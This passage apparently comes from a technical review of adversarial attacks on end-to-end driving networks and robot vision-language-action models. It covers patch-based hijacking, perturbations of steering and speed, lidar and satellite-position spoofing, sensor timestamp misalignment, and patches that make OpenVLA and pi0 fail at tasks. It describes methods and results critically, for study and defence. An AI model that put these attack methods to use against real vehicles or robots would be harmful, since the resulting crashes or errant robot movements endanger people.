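The steering sum did badly on straight roads because the network had learned to steer the car back towards its path from random starting positions during training. Under attack, the car swerved one way and then steered the other way, so the positive and negative angles largely cancelled in the sum, even though the car had left its lane. The steering difference avoids this problem by adding the sizes of both swerves, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the direction of the crash.

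Right turns were by far the most dangerous. No objective produced a collision on a left turn, and the highest collision rate on a straight road was 7.5%. To find out why, Boloor and colleagues traced the network's strongest internal responses back to the pixels that caused them. On a normal right turn, the network responded mainly to the curve of the double yellow line and output a steering value of +0.58, where positive means right. When black lines were added to the road, they produced the strongest responses, and the output changed to −0.18. The responses resembled those on an ordinary left turn, where the kerb produced the strongest responses and the output was −0.24. The researchers suspect that the network treated the painted lines as a kerb and steered away from them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few images from one case.

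Two parallel lines usually caused worse violations than one. Some patterns also affected a second CARLA network, which was trained by reinforcement learning and was easier to attack than the first.

Boloor and colleagues then tried to make the car take a different turn without crashing, which they called hijacking. They first gave the network the navigation command for the attacker's chosen turn and recorded its steering. They then restored the original command and searched for lines that would bring the steering as close as possible to that recording. An attempt succeeded only if the car took the attacker's route without a violation. The attack made the car drive straight on in 25.9% of attempts that started from a right turn and 23.7% of those that started from a left turn. It made the car turn left in only 1.4% of attempts that started from a right turn and in none that started from straight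 driving. Hijacking is harder than causing a crash because it needs the right error at every stage of the turn, whereas almost any large error can cause a crash.

Other researchers have steered vehicles with objects beside the road or in the air. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, Pavlitskaya and colleagues made a car steer towards a roadside patch, and Hanfeld and colleagues used flying patches to draw a drone away from the person it was following. Researchers have since tried patches on the CARLA leaderboard agents and on robots.

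### One perturbation for steering and speed

Boloor and colleagues scored their attacks mainly by steering, although a car that speeds up while turning the wrong way is more dangerous than one that only turns. The UniAda attack targets steering and speed at once. It adds the same faint noise pattern to every frame of a driving clip, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each image. The attack is white-box and was tested only on recordings.

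For each output, the method measures the change Δ that the noise causes and calculates a loss of

(1/β)·exp(−Δ·d/β).

The direction d is +1 if the attacker wants a higher value and −1 if the attacker wants a lower one, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss shrinks as the output moves in that direction and grows quickly if it moves the other way. The method sums the steering and acceleration losses over all frames, then adjusts the noise to reduce the total. One output often responds faster than the other, so the method keeps shifting weight to whichever is lagging.

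Zhang and colleagues posted the paper online in 2026 but wrote it around 2023. They attacked CILR and CILRS, imitation-learning networks that Codevilla and colleagues published in 2019, and MotionTransformer, which dates from 2022. They used seven simulated clips for the first two networks and seven clips from real roads for the third. Each clip was 15 to 66 frames long, and pixel changes were limited to 2 in the simulated clips and 5 in the real ones.

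The attack caused an average steering error of 29.2° and an average speed error of 22.3 km/h in CILRS. The steering error exceeded 3.5° in 96.3% of frames. CILR did only slightly better, with average errors of 25.6° and 19.6 km/h. DeepManeuver, an earlier method that attacks steering alone, produced steering errors of 22.6° in CILRS and 17.0° in CILR.

Attacking steering and speed together also worked better than attacking only one. A version of UniAda that targeted only steering reached a steering deviation of 23.7° on CILRS, 5.5° less than the combined attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the patterns for steering and speed complement each other, which seems reasonable for networks whose outputs share most of their internal features.

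The attack was much weaker against MotionTransformer, with averages of 3.54° and 11.0 km/h. This network also receives optical flow, a map of how parts of the image move between frames. The researchers left the optical flow unchanged and suggest that this may explain the network's resistance. A real attack on the camera would probably disturb the optical flow too, since software calculates it from the same images.

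These errors are difficult to translate into metres. If the 3.54° applied to the front wheels, it would move the car in the earlier example 2.8 metres sideways in one second. If it applied to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, the car would move only about 0.2 metres. Both figures assume that the error lasts and that the controller does not correct it.

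UniAda produces errors that last from frame to frame, but only on the clip for which it calculated the noise. Once a real car began to swerve, its camera would produce images that were not in the clip. The attacker would also have to know the drive in advance and insert the noise between the camera and the network. Noise calculated for CILRS transferred poorly even to CILR, a closely related network.

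### Adversarial Flow Matching

Zeng and colleagues attacked more recent systems with a method they call Adversarial Flow Matching. They tested it on TransFuser, the hybrid that combines camera and lidar data, and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving. Their grey-box attacker has gradients from the Transformer, but not from the later part of the network that turns the Transformer's features into a path.

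The method alters the camera image through a generative network instead of adding noise directly to the pixels. An encoder first compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers. The generative network, trained to turn random noise into realistic images, then runs backwards for one step to find the noise that corresponds to this image. The attack slightly changes both that noise and the direction in which the network moves it, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The changes tend to look natural because the network generates realistic images.

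Over 50 rounds, the method adjusts these two changes to push the Transformer's internal features as far as possible from their original values. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the image, where the road usually is, and to the regions the Transformer relies on most. The objective does not include a steering angle, a speed or a position, so this version of the attack cannot aim for a particular turn.

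In tests on recorded frames, Zeng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused a collision, a departure from the road or a lane deviation above a set threshold. The success rate against TransFuser was 88.2% in ordinary highway scenes and 69.4% at busy intersections. Against SimLingo, it was 87.1% by day and 86.0% at night. The daytime attacks on SimLingo moved the predicted waypoints by 3.4 metres on average.

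In the closed-loop test, SimLingo drove ten simulated routes while the attack altered one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten with no violations. The table compares Adversarial Flow Matching with five existing methods. FGSM and PGD add noise directly from the gradient, FGSM in one step and PGD in several. DiffAttack uses another type of image generator, while PerC-AL and NCF mainly change colours.

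| Attack on SimLingo | Success on daytime recordings | Average share of route completed | Off-road rate | Average collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.5% | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 95.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 60.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 71.4% | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% |
| NCF | 32.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
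| Adversarial Flow Matching | 87.1% | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |

Success rates on recorded frames were a poor predictor of how the attacks affected driving. NCF had the lowest success rate on recordings, yet it kept the car from completing any part of any route. FGSM succeeded on almost 80% of the recorded frames, but the car drove further under it than under any other attack. Zeng and colleagues treat a frozen car as a mild failure and stress that their method forces the car off the road more often. That distinction is sensible, but their attack also left the car stuck on six routes out of ten and caused fewer collisions than the two simplest methods. The clearest advantage of Adversarial Flow Matching is that its images look much closer to the originals than those of FGSM and PGD.

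Altering one frame in ten did so much damage, even though a brief error moves a car only a little, because the errors were large and recurred before the car had fully recovered. The 3.4-metre shift in the planned path is far larger than the steering error in the earlier example, and a large error in every tenth frame can have the same average effect as a small one in every frame. Imitation-trained networks also perform poorly in unfamiliar positions, which probably makes the damage worse. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failures to errors that build up over time, and their plots of the car's distance from its route are consistent with this.

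The main practical obstacle is that the method needs about 6.7 seconds to alter one frame on a powerful graphics card. At 16 m/s the car would travel 107 metres in that time, and at 30 frames per second its camera would record about 200 new images. The delay does not matter in a simulator, which can pause until the altered frame is ready. Zeng and colleagues suggest inserting a few frames at critical moments or printing the patterns in advance as patches. Choosing the right moments does not remove the delay, because the method cannot start without the current image. Printing would remove it, but a printed patch has to work from many distances and angles, and the reported results are for images altered digitally, one at a time.

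The tests of transfer between networks also cast doubt on the claim that the attacker need only know that the target contains a Transformer. Images altered for SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser in only 12.8% of cases. The rate in the other direction was 46.7%, but all six methods fell between 45% and 51% there, including NCF, which reached only 32% by day and 25% at night when it attacked SimLingo directly. An attack should not normally work better when the attacker optimises it for the wrong network, so much of the success rate in this direction may have another cause, such as SimLingo's unfamiliarity with images from TransFuser's dataset.

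### Noise between the modules

An attacker could in principle also alter the data that pass between jointly trained modules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on UniAD in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*. They added noise to the camera images and to four sets of internal vectors, which describe the tracked road users, the map, the predicted movements of others and the car's own intentions. They left out the occupancy grid because UniAD uses it only in the final optimisation step, and they could not calculate a gradient through that step.

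The attack maximises

L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occ + L_plan − Σ_i σ_i‖N_i‖₂.

The first five terms measure the errors in tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction and planning. The last term penalises large noise, where N_i is the noise added at point i and σ_i is its weight. In each of ten rounds, the method runs the whole network, calculates how L depends on every N_i, and moves all the noise a small step in the direction that increases L, while keeping it within a fixed limit. Because all the noise is adjusted together, an error introduced early in the network can combine with errors introduced later.

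On the nuScenes recordings, the average planning error rose from 1.09 to 5.37 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.32% to 4.33%. When Wang and colleagues calculated noise separately for each camera image and did not alter the internal vectors, the planning error was 2.90 metres and the collision rate was 2.27%. Using one noise pattern for all images had little effect, with a planning error of 1.31 metres.

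The noise on each image had already ruined the tracking, reducing the main accuracy score from 0.367 to 0.008. Noise at every interface lowered the score only slightly further, to zero, but almost doubled the planning error. UniAD was evidently still getting useful information by routes other than tracking, and the noise between modules damaged those too.

An attacker is unlikely to need this method. It requires UniAD's parameters, write access to the memory of the computer that runs UniAD, and enough computing power for ten full passes through the network before the next frame arrives. Malware could in principle provide the access, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe work by Yoon and colleagues in which malware alters the camera image inside the system. But malware that can change the internal vectors of a running network can probably change the planned path too, which is simpler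 and more reliable.

The method would make more sense as an attack if the modules ran on separate computers and the attacker controlled only the link between them, or if another program checked the final path against the network's own output. Otherwise the experiment is more useful as a stress test that shows how badly UniAD plans when every interface is wrong at once. Developers could also use the same gradients to find the interface that most needs protection.

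### Tests on real vehicles

No car responded to the altered images in UniAda, which used clips from real roads, or in the module-wise attack on UniAD, so neither was a test on a real vehicle. Boloor and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues did let the car respond, but only in a simulator. None of these results gives a failure rate for a production system such as Tesla's FSD or for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list as an end-to-end design.

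Their review covers papers up to January 2024 and shows that much of the research never has the attacked controller drive a vehicle. To qualify, a paper had to report how the whole vehicle behaved under attack, in a simulator or on a road. The reviewers excluded DeepBillboard, a well-known attack that uses roadside advertisements, because its tests used recordings from cars with human drivers. Of the 50 papers they read in full, only 21 met all their criteria.

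Several of those 21 papers describe attacks on driver assistance that need no access to the car's computer. Sato and colleagues printed road patches that resembled dirty markings and made a lane-centring system steer wrongly. Jing and colleagues used three white dots that a lane detector mistook for lane markings, which led the car into the opposite lane. Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces, and driver-assistance systems reacted as if the people and signs were real. These attacks fit the persistence requirement well, since a patch or a row of dots stays in view for many frames and needs no upkeep.

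The lane attacks are weaker evidence about current end-to-end systems, because they exploit the particular way a network recognises markings, and an update to the network may remove that weakness or create another. An attacker who wants to optimise a patch for Tesla's FSD also lacks its parameters and would have to work with a substitute. The patch can then be much less effective on the real system, as Zeng and colleagues' 12.8% success rate against TransFuser shows. A convincing road test would compare repeated drives with the pattern and with a harmless one of the same size, and would report how far the car left its path before the controller or the driver corrected it.

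## Attacks on the sensor hardware

An attacker can also corrupt the measurement itself by interfering with the physical process a sensor relies on. The controller receives false data from a genuine sensor, so checking the software's integrity does not reveal the attack. The attacker usually does not need to know anything about the network, because a lidar, for example, measures distance the same way whichever controller uses the result. But the attacker often has little control over the effect. A blurred image may well change the brake command, but it is hard to predict how.

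### Blurred and striped images

Many cameras contain a stabiliser, which uses tiny motion sensors to detect shaking and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. Sound can make these sensors vibrate, so that the stabiliser corrects for a movement that never happened and smears the image. The lane lines and the outline of the car ahead then fade in the image the controller receives. If the network no longer responds to that car, it will probably keep the throttle open, and without lane lines the vehicle may drift.

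The wiring between the camera's sensor chip and its processor picks up radio waves, so electromagnetic interference changes the electrical signals that carry the image. Coloured strips then appear across the picture, and the controller's likely command depends on where the strips fall. A strip across the sky may have no effect, while one over the car ahead could delay braking.

Many cameras record an image row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice colours some rows and not others, which leaves stripes in the image. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe GhostStripe, an attack by Guo and colleagues that used this effect to make a recognition system misread traffic signs. Researchers have begun to try similar attacks on robots. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes Phantom Menace, which injects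 physical signals, such as light patterns aimed at the camera, into the sensors of vision-language-action models.

### False laser returns

A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates the distance r to an object from the time t that each pulse takes to return:

r = c·t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. An echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds later therefore means an object 15 metres further away. If the receiver accepts an attacker's pulse as an echo, the lidar reports a point where there is nothing, and enough such points form a phantom car. An attacker can also disrupt the real echoes so that a car disappears from the data. A phantom car will probably make the controller brake, and a missing one may stop it from braking.

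*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026) simulated both attacks on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested nine object detectors, including one that also used cameras. The phantom vehicles appeared 15 to 20 metres ahead for about three seconds at a time. Detectors that did better on clean data tended to handle missing points better but were more likely to report phantom vehicles as real.

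The researchers trace this weakness to a common training practice in which developers paste the laser points of recorded objects into other scenes to give the detector more examples. This explanation is convincing because a phantom vehicle is also a set of recorded points in the wrong scene. However, the benchmark's phantoms are replays of recorded vehicles, so detectors trained this way may be unusually likely to classify them as real. The tests did not include a planner or brakes.

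False returns could also cause errors in the lidar check in TransFuser's creeping rule. A phantom obstacle in front of a stopped car would keep it from moving, while removing the points of a real obstacle could let the car creep into it.

### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are faint when they reach the ground, and many civilian receivers do not verify their origin. An attacker can therefore shift the calculated position by broadcasting stronger imitations with altered timing. A timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 30 metres.

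Vehicles usually combine the satellite reading with motion sensors, often in a Kalman filter, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*. In simplified form, the filter computes

new estimate = p + K·(z − p),

where p is the position predicted from the motion sensors, z is the satellite reading and K is a weight between 0 and 1. A filter can reject a reading that jumps by 50 metres. But the motion sensors' own errors grow with time, so the filter has to accept small corrections. If the false position moves away by a few centimetres per update, the estimate may follow it.

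Given a false satellite position, a car that keeps its lane by comparing its position with a detailed map would steer to correct an error that does not exist. If the estimate is a metre too far left, the car moves a metre right. A hovering drone would make the same kind of correction. An end-to-end car that follows the road by camera uses satellite positioning mainly for its route, so a false position is more likely to make it turn in the wrong place than leave its lane. However, some CARLA agents have rules that check the network's output against the satellite route, and a false position could cause those rules to override correct steering.

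### Camera attacks on two driving agents

Sahu and colleagues tested how camera faults affect two complete end-to-end agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, in closed-loop simulation. Both agents combine three cameras with lidar. InterFuser's network also outputs a map of nearby objects and information about traffic rules, which a safety controller uses to restrict the agent's commands. Both agents drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA. The attacks were black-box and used no queries.

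The researchers imitated the acoustic attack by blurring the images, and the electromagnetic attack by adding coloured strips at three levels of severity. The third attack, "Steal Now, Attack Later", adds faint traces of objects from previously collected data so that a detector reports objects that are not there. It alters the image digitally after capture, so it does not attack the sensor hardware. The researchers changed each pixel by at most 4 or 8.

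Each attack altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second). Each table cell gives the driving score, with the numbers of collisions and red-light violations in brackets. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.2, and neither committed an infraction.

| Attack | TransFuser: every frame | TransFuser: every 4th | TransFuser: every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | InterFuser: every 4th | InterFuser: every 11th |
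|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic blur | 0.1 (11, 3) | 18.0 (3, 0) | 36.0 (2, 0) | 1.5 (2, 1) | 26.1 (1, 1) | 70.0 (0, 1) |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 (3, 0) | 1.1 (7, 0) | 60.0 (1, 0) | 70.0 (0, 1) | 70.0 (0, 1) | 42.0 (1, 1) |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 (5, 1) | 21.6 (3, 0) | 60.0 (1, 0) | 50.0 (1, 0) | 35.0 (1, 1) | 42.0 (1, 1) |
| Interference, low | 13.0 (4, 0) | 13.0 (4, 0) | 60.0 (1, 0) | 70.0 (0, 1) | 100 (0, 0) | 60.0 (1, 0) |
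| Interference, medium | 69.9 (0, 0) | 100 (0, 0) | 21.6 (3, 0) | 100 (0, 0) | 42.0 (1, 1) | 70.0 (0, 1) |
| Interference, high | 0.3 (0, 0) | 100 (0, 0) | 21.6 (3, 0) | 60.0 (1, 0) | 12.6 (3, 1) | 100 (0, 0) |

Blur did the most damage. When it affected every frame, TransFuser got stuck after 65% of the route and InterFuser after 9%. InterFuser's average distance from the lane centre rose from 0.14 to 5.13 metres, and TransFuser's from 0.23 to 1.47 metres. Blurring fewer frames helped both agents, though TransFuser still had two collisions when only every eleventh frame was blurred.

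The ghost objects caused at least one collision in every TransFuser run. The higher pixel limit lowered the score in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in two and raised it in one. These results only weakly support Sahu and colleagues' conclusion that this attack becomes more effective as the limit rises.

The results for electromagnetic interference are erratic. High-severity interference on every frame left TransFuser stuck after about three metres, so it had no collisions but scored close to zero. The same interference on every fourth frame did not change the score. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the strips cover something important.

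Chance may explain some of it too. They report one result for each setting, on a single route, and acknowledge that the simulator is partly random. One collision with a vehicle takes 40 points off an otherwise perfect score. InterFuser scored higher in three runs with interference than in its normal run, because the normal run had timed out after many unnecessary stops. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to attribute to chance, but small differences between the other settings are weak evidence of a real effect.

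### The case for a second sensor

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out the usual argument for combining sensors, which is that if an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once, at least one still provides correct data, and a suitable fusion method can rely on it. For example, a patch that hides a slowing car ahead from the camera does not change how the car's bumper reflects a laser pulse.

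When the camera and lidar disagree, the controller can't determine which is correct. Suppose that separate attacks fool the camera and the lidar half the time each, independently. If the controller brakes when either sensor reports a car, an attacker can hide a real car only a quarter of the time, but can fake one three-quarters of the time because a phantom in either sensor triggers the brakes. If the controller brakes only when both sensors report a car, the two probabilities are reversed. With three independent sensors and a majority vote, both risks are lower than with a single sensor, provided that each attack succeeds less than half the time.

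An engineer can choose such a rule in late fusion, where each sensor has its own detector and the software combines the detections. In early fusion, one network combines the sensors' data or internal features and learns how much weight to give each sensor. TransFuser and InterFuser use early fusion. Ordinary driving recordings are unlikely to teach the network which sensor to trust during an attack.

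The CARLA results are direct evidence that a clean second sensor may not be enough. The attacks left the lidar intact, yet TransFuser had 51 collisions in 18 attacked runs. InterFuser had only 13, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, but it ran 12 red lights, compared with four for TransFuser. Lidar cannot detect the colour of traffic lights, so it offers no backup for reading them. The study did not include camera-only versions of the agents, so it cannot show how many collisions the lidar prevented.

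These are the only driving tests in this section of attacks on an end-to-end controller. The rest of the evidence on fusion comes from separate perception models or from modular cars.

### Objects that deceive both sensors

Cao and colleagues challenged the assumption that an attacker can't corrupt every sensor at once. They optimised the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, so that both the lidar and the camera would fail to detect it. Changing the shape moves the points where laser pulses hit the object and changes how light and shadow fall on it in the camera image. The attacker therefore needs only one object and doesn't have to synchronise separate attacks.

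The attack was white-box. The researchers simulated how the object appeared to both sensors using differentiable functions, which let them calculate how each change in its shape would affect the detectors. They tested three types of object against the fusion software of two modular driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, using 100 recorded scenes for each type. The success rate exceeded 91%. Objects designed for one fusion method worked against another about 75% of the time.

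In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. In physical tests, a lidar mounted on a vehicle missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested lidar and camera together only at miniature scale, where both missed the object at 85% to 90% of positions. The attack does not target radar. Cao and colleagues respond that emergency braking systems, which may use radar, often fail to prevent crashes. That is a good reason not to rely on these systems, but it does not show that the object would evade radar.

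An attacker can also corrupt only the lidar while keeping its data consistent with the camera image. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, so a car in an image could be at many points along the line of sight. The frustum attack, which Gupta and Passerone attribute to Hallyburton and colleagues, exploits this by placing false lidar points along that line. Points placed beyond a slowing car could make it appear further away, and the controller might brake too late. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on five camera-lidar models with three types of fusion.

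### A patch against a fused model

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked only the camera and left the lidar data clean. Early fusion processes camera and lidar features together, so a large enough error in the camera features can change the result. The camera is nonetheless the less promising target, since detectors that use only lidar outperform those that use only cameras.

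Researchers used the gradients of six camera-lidar detectors to design patches for recorded nuScenes scenes. Patches attached to an object reduced the detectors' average confidence in that object from 0.728 to 0.156. For a camera-only detector, confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095. The lidar reduced the damage slightly, but not enough to make detection reliable.

Patches on the road worked against only two of the six detectors. Overall detection accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for the worse affected one and hardly changed for the other four. How well a network with lidar is protected therefore depends on how it combines its sensors. A test with real patches combined staged photographs with lidar data from the original recordings. Detection confidence for three pedestrians fell by about two-thirds, but the test did not include a car that had to brake for them.

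### Measurements from different moments

Fusion also assumes that the image and the lidar scan show the same moment. The software usually pairs them by timestamp, choosing the scan that minimises

|t_camera − t_lidar|

and accepting the pair if the difference is below a tolerance. It does not compare the contents. An attacker who falsifies the timestamps can therefore make an old scan appear current, even though every measurement in it is genuine.

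*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a temporal misalignment attack called DejaVu. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, and could then tamper with the shared clock, forge a sensor's timestamps or resend old scans while impersonating the lidar. Unlike sound or radio interference, the attack happens after the sensor has made its measurement.

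On the KITTI driving recordings, delaying the lidar by one frame reduced a lidar-camera detector's accuracy for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. BEVFusion, a newer detector, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 on nuScenes with a one-frame lidar delay, and to 9.6 when both sensors were a frame late. A system that tracked cars depended more on the camera, and its accuracy fell by 73% when the camera was three frames late.

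The detector's insensitivity to a late image is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' results. An image delayed by a tenth of a second is still an ordinary image, whereas a patch contains whatever pattern most disrupts the network.

The fall to 9.7 may partly reflect misplaced boxes rather than missed vehicles, because KITTI's usual test requires a 70% overlap between the predicted and true boxes. If a car drives at 16 m/s and its lidar scans ten times a second, a one-scan delay misplaces a parked vehicle by 1.6 metres. For a moving vehicle, the error depends on how fast the gap is closing. The slowing car ahead appears only half a metre too far away if the gap is closing at 5 m/s, but the error for oncoming traffic can reach three metres per scan at a closing speed of 30 m/s.

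Shahriar and colleagues also tested the attack on a simulated car running the modular Autoware system, by repeatedly replacing new lidar scans with old ones. In one case, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The tests show that these failures can happen but give no failure rate, and the researchers did not try the attack on a physical vehicle.

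They did not test an end-to-end controller either. TransFuser's early fusion could make it vulnerable, but it does not need an accurate bounding box around every car to plan its waypoints. Its planned path may therefore change less than the loss of detection accuracy suggests.

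## Attacks on robot models that take language and images

The driving networks described so far received sensor readings and, at most, a route or a short command such as "turn right". A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a full-sentence instruction about the objects in them, such as "put the bread slice into the basket". Researchers have mostly attacked VLAs that control a robot arm at a table, and almost all their measurements come from a simulator.

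### From a sentence and an image to a movement

Most of this research uses OpenVLA, an open-source model with a typical structure. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write it as

y = f_act( f_llm( [ f_prj( f_v(x) ), tok(c) ] ) ),

where x is the camera image, c is the instruction and y is the command to the arm. The calculation has four parts:

1. The vision encoder f_v divides the image into small regions and describes each one with a list of numbers. OpenVLA combines the outputs of two existing encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.
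2. The projector f_prj converts these descriptions into tokens of the kind that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model f_llm processes the image tokens together with tok(c), the tokens of the instruction. Its attention weights determine how strongly each word draws on each region of the image.
4. The action head f_act turns the result into a command, usually seven numbers that move the hand, rotate it, and open or close the gripper.

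After each movement, the loop repeats with the same instruction.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) differ most in how they produce movements. OpenVLA's language model outputs action tokens, which software translates into movements, while π0 generates a continuous series of movements. World action models are similar to VLAs but also learn to predict how the scene will change.

The usual test is LIBERO, in which a simulated robot arm attempts four sets of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A run succeeds if the arm completes its task within a fixed number of steps. OpenVLA succeeds in about three-quarters of runs, and a retrained version called OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in about 97%. Unless stated otherwise, the rates below are averages over the four sets.

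### What the language model adds to the attack surface

Anyone who can write or alter the instruction can change what the robot does without interfering with its sensors. An attacker can also target the link between words and objects. To move the bread, the model has to connect the word "bread" with the right part of the image. If a patch draws attention that should go to the bread, the arm may reach for the wrong place even though the encoder represented the bread correctly.

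VLA developers usually start from a public vision-language model, so many robots may contain the same encoder or retrained versions of it. This helps attackers, who can study the public version without access to a robot. Attackers can also use backdoors, but must plant them during training.

Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why a patch made for one model should affect another. They assume that the target's image features are roughly a linear function of the substitute's features, f_target(x) = f_substitute(x)·A + e(x), where e(x) is the part that the matrix A does not explain. If a patch changes the substitute's features by Δz, the change Δg in the target's features satisfies

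‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A)·‖Δz‖ − ε.

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and ε limits how much the patch can change e. The inequality is correct but may guarantee little. In the researchers' test, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, so ε could be large. If the right-hand side is negative, the inequality provides no useful bound. A change in the features also may not change the robot's movement, so the argument depends on experiments.

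### Three outcomes under one name

Suppose that an attacker wants a robot arm to stay still when it should put bread in a basket. The task fails if the bread is not in the basket when time runs out, and the robot moves wrongly if the arm departs from its normal path. The robot performs the attacker's chosen action only if the arm stays still. An arm that drops the bread beside the basket fails the task without doing what the attacker wanted, and an arm that takes a detour may still complete the task.

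Many researchers report only the failure rate, under the name "attack success rate". Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, do this even for an attack designed to force a particular action. They also report a separate measure, attack precision, which is much more informative about control. It is the average share of steps in which the robot's action matches the attacker's target:

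precision = (1/N)·Σ_i T_target,i / T_i,

where T_i is the number of steps in run i and T_target,i is the number that match.

Delays complicate the count further. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, use a score of 1 for a failed run and

(T_attack − T_normal) / (T_max + 1 − T_normal)

for a run that succeeds late. If a task normally takes 100 steps, takes 160 under attack and has a limit of 220, the score is about 0.5. In one of their tests, 33.4% of runs failed but the average score was 67.6%. A reader who mistook the score for a failure rate would think the attack twice as effective as it was.

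A failure rate is also a poor measure of danger, because an arm that freezes and an arm that hits somebody each count as one failed run.

### Patches made from the encoders

Taowen Wang and colleagues published an early systematic study of adversarial patches against VLAs in 2024. Their attacks required all of OpenVLA's parameters, along with knowledge of how the model represents actions or which arm it controls. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) relaxed these requirements in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) requires the parameters of only the image and text encoders, and no knowledge of the robot.

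EDPA tries to change how closely each part of the image matches each word. Let p_i be the encoder's description of image region i, p_i′ its description after the patch is added, and w_j the description of word j. One part of the objective is to maximise

(1/NM)·Σ_i Σ_j |cos(p_i, w_j) − cos(p_i′, w_j)|,

where N is the number of regions, M is the number of words, and cos measures how similar two descriptions are. The other part pushes each p_i′ away from p_i regardless of the instruction. Xu and colleagues gave this part four times as much weight, so EDPA is mainly an attack on vision.

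They tested it on three models in LIBERO. The patch covered about 5% of the image.

| Model | Success without a patch | With a random patch | With an EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

OpenVLA performed 21 points worse with the random patch, which served as a control, so a good part of its decline came from having any unfamiliar patch in view. The optimised patch still did far more damage than the random one in every model.

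Xu and colleagues made a patch for each model from that model's own encoders, so the results table does not show whether a patch made for one model works on another. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a second camera on the arm's wrist, and a separate patch was pasted into each camera's images. A printed patch on the tabletop could not produce those images, because its position in the wrist camera's view would change as the arm moved. The tests on these two models therefore differ considerably from a physical attack. Xu and colleagues also propose a defence that retrains the image encoder.

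Many of the patterns looked like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders became too sensitive to arms because nearly all the training images contained one. That may explain part of the weakness, but Lu and colleagues later produced an effective patch that did not look like an arm.

### A patch that transfers between models

Lu and colleagues went further and assumed the attacker has no access to the target model. The attacker makes a single patch using the parameters of a substitute OpenVLA model, then shows it to other models. The main objective again pushes the image features away from their normal values. A second term draws the attention of the instruction's words to the patch, and a third makes the patch's features resemble words such as "open" and "left" while moving them away from the actual instruction.

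The patch cut the success rate from 98.3% to 5.8% for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four sets of tasks. For versions trained on one set each, the rate fell from 97.0% to 43.5%. These are strong results for an attacker without access to the target, but OpenVLA-OFT is derived directly from the substitute model.

The patch lowered π0's success rate only from 92.0% to 86.0%. Xu and colleagues' random patch had lowered it by about 5 points. The two tests differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the 6-point drop may come from the presence of a patch rather than its pattern.

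The language terms also contributed very little. In a test on OpenVLA-OFT, the full method reduced the success rate to 61.5%. Removing the attention term raised the rate to 62.5%, and removing the word-matching term raised it to 63.5%, but chance alone could produce these differences with 400 runs per condition. Removing the feature-changing objective, however, raised the rate to 85.8%. So far, the evidence that these patches work by breaking the link between words and objects is weak.

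### Seeing only the start of a task

The patches above came from large collections of images. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker only the first 10 to 40 images of a run and applied a fixed patch to all the later ones. This attacker knows less about the task than Lu and colleagues' attacker but more about the model, because the method needs the model's attention weights and a way to calculate how the patch affects them. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access, although it is close to white-box.

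The method places the patch where the instruction's words direct the most attention. The pattern is designed to draw the attention of nouns such as "bowl" away from the right objects and to turn the arm in the direction that would bend its path most sharply. When the attacker had seen 30 images, the attack made OpenVLA fail in 81.0% of runs and Hume, another VLA, fail in about 84% on average. With only 10 images, OpenVLA failed in 58.7% of runs.

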